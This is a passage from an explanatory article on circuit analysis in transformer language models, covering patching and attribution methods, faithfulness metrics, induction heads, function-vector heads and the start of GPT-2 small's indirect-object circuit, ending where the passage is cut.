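# Circuit analysis of transformer networks and how far its findings generalise

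## What a transformer circuit is and how one is found

Circuit analysis explains a behaviour of a neural network by finding the few internal parts that produce it and saying what each part computes. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to recover readable algorithms from trained networks, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Most of the work since 2021 concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Researchers have found circuits for several narrow behaviours, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject or ending a sentence with the right name. How far these findings hold beyond the prompts and models studied is much less settled.

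### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model reads text and predicts the next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The same word can be split differently depending on where it appears. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that "Ralph" with a space before it may be one token, while at the start of a paragraph it becomes "R" and "alph".

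A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from some token positions to others, and an MLP block, which works on one position at a time. The MLP block multiplies the vector up into a larger set of numbers, the neurons (typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries), passes each through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result back down. At any one position, then, a layer does this:

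new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

Each component only adds to the residual stream, so the vector that reaches layer 9 is the original token vector plus the separate outputs of every earlier head and MLP block. A head in layer 9 can therefore use what an MLP block wrote in layer 2 without any layer in between processing it. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. They show that multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a much later one gives a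 measure of how strongly the two connect.

One can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each component to every later component that could read its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Layer normalisation complicates this picture slightly. It rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so the contributions add up exactly only once that scale is fixed.

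### Where a head looks and what it copies

Four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O, govern an attention head. Write x(i) for the residual stream at position i. The head compares x(i) with the stream at each position j that is not later than i, and the comparison yields a score:

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ (QᵀK) x(j)

A softmax over all the permitted j turns these scores into positive weights A(i, j) that sum to one. This is the attention pattern. The head then adds to position i a weighted sum of what stands at the other positions:

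output(i) = sum over j of A(i, j) · (OV) x(j)

Q and K affect the result only through their product, and so do O and V. Elhage and colleagues accordingly treat a head as two matrices. The QK matrix sets where the head looks, and the OV matrix sets what it copies from there into the stream. (Running a model this way would be very wasteful, which is why actual code keeps the four apart.)

The split makes heads much easier to study, and it also predicts a type of mistake. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and the score of "bay" after "keep … at". Its OV matrix acts only on "keep", whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the head must also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their small models.

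Because of additivity, the logits of a model with a single attention layer and no MLP blocks are a sum of separate paths: one straight from the token to the output, which mostly captures pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", and one through each head. With two layers, heads in the second can read what heads in the first wrote. This allows more interesting mechanisms, including induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" leaves MLP blocks out of most of its analysis and calls this a major weakness, explaining that its authors had far less success in understanding them.

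### From image features to transformer components

The idea of a circuit comes from work on vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron and made three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, now known as universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

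One example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights favour windows at the top of the image patch and wheels at the bottom, so a small algorithm can be read from the weights. The evidence for universality was thinner. A couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, had appeared in several image models, which the paper calls anecdotal evidence. It labels all three of its claims speculative, and models the list on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

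In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a transformer circuit as a subgraph of the model that is responsible for some behaviour. They use whole attention heads as nodes, where Olah and colleagues used features, and acknowledge that this makes their definition coarser. Hanna and colleagues add that the circuit should be the smallest subgraph that still behaves like the full model on the task. In work on transformers, then, a circuit usually means a small set of components and connections that still produces a behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled.

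### The workflow, step by step

The search for a circuit starts with a task the model does well, since a behaviour the model lacks has no mechanism to find. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that GPT-2 small correctly completes 92% of their name-picking sentences but correctly answers only 6% of their simple multiple-choice questions and none of their addition problems.

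Researchers next write pairs of prompts. Each pair has a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that has the same form but calls for a different answer. For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet", which should lead to "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which should lead to "is". The usual metric for comparing the answers is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, recommend it over plain probability because it cancels out the effect of components that raise both scores equally. Probability can also fail to reveal components that lower the right answer's score.

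The corrupted prompt largely defines what the researcher is looking for. If the two prompts differ only in "keys" and "key", the search can find only the parts of the model that depend on grammatical number. It will miss parts that behave the same in both runs, even if the model relies heavily on them to process the sentence.

The next step is activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another to measure its causal effect. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores every activation, then runs the clean prompt again with one head's output replaced by its stored value from the corrupted run. If the preference for "are" drops sharply, the model needed that head. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether the head is enough to restore some of the behaviour. The two tests can give different results, for instance when a second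 head can take over the first one's role.

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so the result does not show which connection carried the effect. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for language models, replaces a head's output only along selected paths, such as the direct path from one head to the query input of another, and leaves it unchanged along the others. They used it to trace their circuit backwards, first finding the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on.

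### Ranking parts by attribution

Exact patching needs a separate run for each edge, tens of thousands of them even in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate. For an edge from component u to component v, let z(u) be the output of u in the clean run, z′(u) its output in the corrupted run, and L a loss that rises as the metric falls. The attribution score is

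score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (gradient of L with respect to the input of v)

This multiplies how far v's input would move (the first factor) by how fast the loss changes as that input changes (the gradient). Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

The gradient can mislead when a component is already saturated on the clean prompt. A small change to its input then has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero and the edge looks unimportant, even though the full change from clean to corrupted would wreck the answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring which inputs matter to a network. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient at each blend, and replaces the single gradient with their average. Five blends were enough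 in their tests, so the method takes little compute.

Subject–verb agreement shows how EAP-IG can improve on plain EAP. On GPT-2 small, circuits from plain EAP were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, nothing was left of them once nodes with no incoming connection were removed. EAP-IG avoided this problem by giving a high score to an essential edge, the one from the token vectors to the first MLP block. On the name-picking task with logit difference, however, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG is better than EAP at picking out the few dozen highest-ranked edges, but it does not consistently estimate individual patching effects more accurately.

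Exact patching scores each edge alone, but removing many edges together may have a quite different effect. That may be part of why Mueller and colleagues found that exact patching did not always produce the best circuits. EAP-IG did best on average across their tasks. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all these variants still need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, which favours tasks that fit a template.

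Once the edges are scored, the researcher keeps the top ones. Most researchers rank edges by absolute score, so that those that work against the right answer stay in. Researchers also choose the cut-off. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1–2% of edges and at least 85% of the model's performance, while *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes a search for the smallest circuit that reaches 80%. Ready-made software can now do much of this, and one toolkit, *CircuitKIT* (2026), lists 13 stable discovery algorithms.

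### Switching off the rest

To check the selection, the researcher ablates everything outside it and tests whether the model still shows the behaviour. Ablating a component means replacing its real output, and several replacements are possible.

Zero ablation simply sets a component's output to zero, but later layers may depend on the component's usual average, so a zero can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of related prompts. This removes information that varies between the prompts, such as which name appeared, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name appeared at all. However, the average can still be a value the model never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean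 is at the centre, where there are no activations.

Counterfactual ablation avoids this by inserting the component's activation from the corrupted prompt, a value that occurs in practice. For the agreement task, every edge outside the circuit then carries information from a sentence about one key, and the circuit alone has to produce "are". The choice among these methods matters because small changes in method can shift faithfulness scores a good deal, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*.

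Some studies also keep all outgoing connections of each selected component, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls the first approach the weaker test, because components can then use connections that nobody claimed were part of the circuit.

The remaining components and connections form a wiring diagram that researchers still have to interpret. They look at which tokens each attention head attends to, or multiply its output by the unembedding matrix to see which words it promotes. This evidence is correlational, so they treat their interpretations as hypotheses to test with further interventions. For example, if a head seems to lower the score of whatever token it attends to, ablating it should remove that suppression.

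### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller and colleagues use this formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the metric, usually the logit difference, averaged over many prompts. C is the circuit, "full" is the intact model, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated.

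Suppose that on the agreement task the intact model scores "are" 4.0 higher than "is". With everything ablated to its value on the corrupted prompt, the model scores "is" 2.0 higher, so the metric is −2.0. The circuit alone gives 2.8. Its faithfulness is (2.8 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 4.8 / 6.0 = 0.8. Dividing 2.8 by 4.0 would give 0.7, because it ignores that the baseline is −2.0 rather than zero.

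A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the model on this metric. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit does better alone than the intact model, as a set of 189 heads did in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). This can happen when ablation removes parts that were lowering the model's performance. Wang and colleagues instead use the plain difference between the model's performance and the circuit's. *MechRL* (2026) compares the full distribution over next tokens, scaled so that the empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

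Larger circuits tend to score higher on faithfulness, so a score at a single size can favour a method that keeps too much of the network. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of edges to all of them, and measure the area between the resulting curve and the line at 1, where lower is better. For name picking in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small open model, this area was 0.72 for random circuits, 0.15 for EAP and 0.02 for EAP-IG. They also report the area under the curve, which rewards finding parts that help performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a research competition that used both measures.

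A faithful circuit can still miss half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which suffices to give the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, yet the model uses both. Completeness is their remedy: the circuit should contain all the parts the model uses for the task. To test it, one knocks out the same set of parts K from both the circuit C and the model M, and compares the performance F of what is left:

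incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This gap should be small for every subset K of the circuit. In the imagined model, if C is the first sub-circuit and K is all of C, removing K leaves the circuit empty and it fails, while the model still works using its second sub-circuit. The large gap shows that C is missing the second sub-circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all, so in practice researchers sample a few or search for ones that produce a large gap. Hanna and colleagues add that nobody has a clear rule for choosing sensible sets to knock out.

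Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contain nothing irrelevant. As Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, a set of teaching notes, write it, each part v should have some set K of other circuit parts for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K is there because of redundancy. In the model with two sub-circuits, removing a part of the first changes nothing as long as the second is running, so one has to knock out the second before the part's contribution shows. The three criteria date from 2022 and are still in use, but papers report faithfulness far more readily than the other two, largely because it is so much cheaper to measure.

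### Features, superposition and transcoders

Heads and MLP blocks are convenient nodes, but an MLP block does too much to describe in one line. Single neurons are often hard to describe this briefly too. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A feature here means a direction or unit in the activations that represents one describable property of the input.

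Superposition is the proposal that a network stores more features than it has neurons because features share neurons. In InceptionV1, a neuron that cleanly detects cars feeds into a layer where the car feature is spread across neurons that mainly detect dogs. This sharing does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Researchers still disagree about how much superposition explains of the inner workings of language models.

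If features do share neurons, an analyst needs a way to separate them. A transcoder is an auxiliary network trained to imitate an MLP block using readable features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features can then replace the block as nodes in a circuit. A method for building such circuits appeared in March 2025 in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers. It maps the computation behind a model's response to a single prompt as an attribution graph, which shows how the input tokens and features influence one another and the output. The transcoder makes the computation easier to read, but the researcher is then partly studying an imitation of the model.

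### Four tests of systematic understanding

A circuit with a good faithfulness score accounts for one behaviour, on one set of prompts, in one model. Faithfulness scores alone can't show whether a collection of such accounts amounts to a systematic understanding of transformers. Four tests break that question into things researchers can check.

A sound account of a circuit predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. Olah and colleagues held that circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands one should be able to say what will change when the weights change. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this by changing prompts. Their name-picking circuit works by detecting which name occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Mentioning the already repeated name once more did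 no harm. This is a real but modest prediction, since Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit.

The account should also hold for other prompts and tasks. A circuit found on one sentence template may depend on that template's word order or length. The direct check is to score the circuit on a different set of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this with variants of the name-picking sentence that reorder the names, add filler or use the passive. Hanna and colleagues test across tasks by running one task's circuit on another task's prompts.

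Checking whether a circuit recurs in other models tests the universality claim of 2020. Rai and colleagues observe that if circuits recur, findings from small models can inform the study of large ones, but if they do not, each new model needs its own investigation. Researchers can disagree about what counts as the same circuit, because head 5 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* applies one testing protocol to several models, including SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and compares the results.

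Coverage, the share of what a model does that known circuits explain, is the hardest of the four to quantify. The name-picking circuit involves 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. It doesn't explain what the other 118 do, or what the same 26 do in text without names. Even full coverage might not feel like understanding. Elhage and colleagues could give every weight in their one-layer model a meaning, but this produced tables of about 2.5 billion entries for each head, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Olah and colleagues accepted from the start that claims about circuits are much smaller than claims about whole models, but hoped that, with enough effort, the large claims would break down into small ones.

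## Induction heads and the copying of repeated patterns

If B followed A earlier in a text and A now appears again, an induction head raises the score of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in a two-layer model without MLP blocks and worked out from its weights how they operate. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then proposed that the same mechanism might account for most of what large models learn from their prompts. Later researchers have found the copying mechanism in many other transformers, but their experiments have considerably narrowed this broader proposal.

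### The two heads at work

Both groups used the opening of the first Harry Potter book as a test passage. It mentions "the Dursleys" several times, and the tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". Call "urs" A and "leys" B. When "urs" comes up again, the model should predict "leys". Two heads in different layers make this possible:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At B's position, it adds A's identity to the residual stream, which now records both that this token is B and that the token before it was A.
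2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A compares A with what stands at every earlier position. The best match is B's position, because of the record that the previous-token head left there.
3. The induction head copies B from that position and so raises the logit of B.

The matching happens in the QK matrix. Write t(A) for the token vector of A and P for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. After the first layer, the residual stream at B's position j is

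x(j) = t(B) + P t(A) + other terms

At the second A, position i, the stream still contains t(A). The induction head's attention score, x(i)ᵀ (QᵀK) x(j), therefore includes the term

t(A)ᵀ (QᵀK) P t(A)

Training shapes (QᵀK)P so that this term is large when the tokens on its two sides are the same and small when they differ. Suppose the match scores 8 and a hundred other positions score 0. The softmax then gives B's position e⁸ / (e⁸ + 100), or about 97% of the attention. The OV matrix does the copying by reading t(B) from the same position and raising the logit for B.

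Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the first head's output feeds into the second head's K matrix. In principle, heads can also combine through Q, which changes what the later head searches for, or through V, which changes what it copies. In small two-layer models, composition seemed mainly to form induction heads.

The weights support this account. A positive eigenvalue in the OV matrix means, roughly, that some combination of tokens raises its own score, as copying requires. In the matching term, a positive eigenvalue means that tokens match themselves. All the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for the strength of their composition, which did not guarantee positive eigenvalues. The heads also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing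 which words usually go together does not help. When the current token has not appeared before, an induction head attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing.

A head can pass a behavioural test for induction without having the wiring described above. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position to the current A, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

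### Why one attention layer is not enough

In the first layer, the residual stream at B's position contains only B and, in some models, its place in the text, with no information that A came before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that two layers are needed because B and the second A initially share no information that a head could match.

The heads in one-layer models copy more crudely than induction heads. They can raise the score of an earlier token wherever it is generally plausible, for example by predicting "lambda" after a backslash because "lambda" appeared before. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads copied this way. Such a head relies on having learned that "lambda" can follow a backslash, whereas an induction head can continue a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training.

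A very large one-layer model could still solve the task by other means. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that it would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that solves it.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models, ranging from a single layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and saved snapshots of each during training. They defined induction heads by behaviour because MLP blocks made the weights of most of these models too hard to interpret. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

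The usual score for prefix matching is an average of attention weights. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) writes it as follows, for a sequence of N tokens repeated once:

induction score = 1/(N − 1) × sum over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1 of A(i, i − N + 1)

Here A(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. The token at position i first appeared at i − N, so i − N + 1 is the position just after that first appearance. A perfect induction head scores 1.

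To measure learning from the prompt, Olsson and colleagues compared early and late predictions:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from the extra 450 tokens, though later papers often flip the sign. Before a certain point in training, the benefit was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability.

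This jump happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and somewhat earlier in the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve had a bump there, the only place where its decline temporarily steepened. Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change. It occurred in every model with more than one layer, and the benefit then stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, whether the model was tiny or had 13 billion parameters.

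Individual predictions changed as expected from copying. The model became better at finishing "Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

Two things that appear together in training may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. Their "smeared key" models mix the key at each position (the vector that K produces there) with the key of the position before, in a proportion s that the model learns:

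new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

The token before B can now affect the match without an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models went through the jump that ordinary one-layer models never show, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

The ablations are stronger evidence still. In small attention-only models, removing heads one at a time showed that almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP blocks, induction heads clearly contributed, but heads and MLP blocks can interact, so the effect of removing a head no longer measures that head's own contribution. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models.

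For large models they relied on examples and analogy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences but also matched words across English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number shows whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From the colon, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads use the same mechanism to match and copy things that are similar, where simple induction heads need them to be identical. The training curves of small and large models also looked alike. They rated their own evidence as follows:

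| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also named the rival explanation they found most plausible. The phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then form together with many other composed heads, and in a large model those other heads could account for most of the in-context learning.

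### The copying mechanism keeps turning up

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it covers. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Setting that head to zero significantly reduced copying in three models but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family. Zeroing the MLP block in the same layer reduced copying at least as much, though this method, zero ablation, can give noisy results.

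Redundancy may explain the weak effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much a model's predictions improve when it sees a random sequence for the second time. Five heads with high induction scores accounted for 60.8% of this improvement. A wider group of heads, which the study identified from the weights alone, accounted for nearly all of it, even though most of the additional heads had very little effect when ablated individually. The result held in six models, from GPT-2 small to one with 2.8 billion parameters. In the larger models, the group can include more than half of a layer's heads, so it narrows down the mechanism much less.

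Models also form fewer induction heads when they have another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 4 induction heads in 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component, against 13–15 in ordinary models of the same size. The modified models copied better. This fits the view that ordinary training produces induction heads because copying helps predict text. Induction heads are also one part of the larger name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small.

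### Function-vector heads and learning from examples

"In-context learning" has two common meanings. Olsson and colleagues used it to mean that a model's predictions improve as the text gets longer. Most other researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues discussed both meanings and chose the first because it does not depend on which tasks are selected.

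In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads output a compact summary of the task. In a prompt that lists words with their opposites, for instance, these heads output something like "give the antonym".

Function-vector heads were identified by first shuffling the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer showed the task. Each head's average output from intact prompts was then patched in, and the head was scored by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The top 2% of heads on this measure had no overlap with the top 2% of induction heads in seven of the models, and 5–15% overlap in the others. The two scores were still correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th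 percentile for induction.

Because of this correlation, removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that encode the task, which can make the results of an ablation study misleading. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and ablated function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

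In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way lowered few-shot accuracy only slightly, about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads lowered it sharply, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect. By contrast, in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss at late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, though this difference shrank with model size.

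So both groups can be right about what they measured. The experiment leaves some doubt about heads that play both roles, because leaving them intact does not show which role makes them useful. But function-vector heads with low induction scores still mattered a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that few-shot learning comes mainly from literal copying.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in three models. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. Over a text of 4,096 tokens, however, the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position, while the harm from removing function-vector heads levelled off. In two models with unusual layer designs, induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting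 later tokens.

### Copying words and copying meanings

Literal copying also fails to explain translation, since the right word is not in the prompt and may have a different number of tokens than the original. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words or names. They studied Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia, four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

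Feucht and colleagues tested heads on words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched a head's output from a prompt that contained the word earlier into one that did not, at the position just before "w". If the patch raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads. These heads attend to the end of a word, where models tend to store its meaning, while token induction heads attend to the next token to copy. The top heads of the two kinds overlapped little.

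They then gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete, and ablated the top heads of each kind. In Llama-2, removing concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. Removing token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left the tasks about meaning intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because either route can copy them. Llama-3 and OLMo-2 behaved similarly, while the effect of removing token heads in Pythia was less clear. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

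With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2 paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated. Llama-3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

When Feucht and colleagues patched the output of the top 80 concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, Llama-2 tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language and kept the meaning. Translation thus seems to need one set of heads for the word and another for the task. The two sets overlap, however, since in both Llama models the top concept head was also the top function-vector head.

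Attention heads can also apply a rule inferred from earlier examples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines sums whose answers are all one too high, so the model has to pick up the extra "+1" from the examples. The heads responsible connect to earlier heads much as induction heads do, but they carry forward the function "+1", and each head supplies a different piece of it. Similar heads appeared in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models.

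These findings partly support the idea of "fuzzy" induction from 2022. Matching something earlier in the prompt and bringing information forward seems to be a general pattern. But if induction heads are the ones that copy random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues defined them, then other heads do much of this work.

### Training models with less reason to copy

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads through the training of the Pythia models, an open family with public training snapshots. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun with high induction scores, but no induction head had begun with a high function-vector score. They speculated that induction helps the more complex function-vector mechanism develop, and suggested removing induction heads during training to test this.

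In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with one billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one of them, they left out of the loss every token that completes a pair already seen in the text, so that the model gained nothing directly from copying it. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

In the model trained with less reason to copy, accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66% relative to the ordinary model. A control model was trained with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy and the ordinary model with 93.7%, while the altered model reached 13.3%. At some point in training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads exceeded an induction score of 0.8, compared with one head in the altered model. A high induction score did not prove that a head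 was copying. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the altered model lowered the score of the correct token, as did two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

The altered model was still largely capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying it, such as naming a country's capital, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. With such cases excluded, the altered model did better than the ordinary one, at 22.1% against 15.1%. It also still formed function-vector heads, which remained important to its performance.

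This kind of learning therefore does not require an abrupt rise in induction heads. Weak copying may still contribute, since the training did not remove it entirely. Accuracy was also low in both models (4–6% on translation). The main comparison used only one training run per method, though Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in extra runs and at 2.8 billion parameters.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It estimates which training texts contribute most to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and even meaningless strings. Removing high-influence samples, up to 10% of the training samples, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form faster. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little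 effect. The in-context learning score rose and fell with the heads, which Chen and colleagues take as direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning.

But their measure is again the difference in loss between late and early tokens. Repetitive text may also teach a model other things that improve this score, and they acknowledge that there may be hidden common causes. Şahin and colleagues show how much the measure depends on copying. Over all tokens, the score jumped in their ordinary model and got worse in the altered one. When they counted only tokens that literal copying could not predict, the jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

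## How GPT-2 small picks the right name

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Later work has found that the model also uses most of these heads in other versions of the sentence, but that the simple algorithm they were thought to carry out is incomplete.

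The sentences came from 15 templates, each with the two names in either order. Names came from a list of 100, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since many other words can follow "to".

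Three steps are enough to solve the task: list the names in the sentence, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that their circuit implements this procedure.

### From the second "John" to "Mary"

In the example sentence, the heads work as follows:

1. At "went", the token after the first "John", previous-token heads record that "John" came just before.
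2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", which they find through the record left there. Both kinds of head write information about where the first "John" stands, which also shows that the name is a repeat.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring this information forward.
4. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. The S-inhibition heads have changed what they look for, so they mostly avoid "John" and copy "Mary".
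5. Negative name-mover heads attend to "Mary" too, but they lower her score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

The remaining class, the backup name movers, takes over much of the copying when the ordinary name movers are out of action.

An induction head would normally promote the token that followed the earlier "John", which here is "went". In this circuit, later heads instead use its output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

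### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching, working back from the output. Each sentence had a counterpart with three unrelated names, none repeated, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to".

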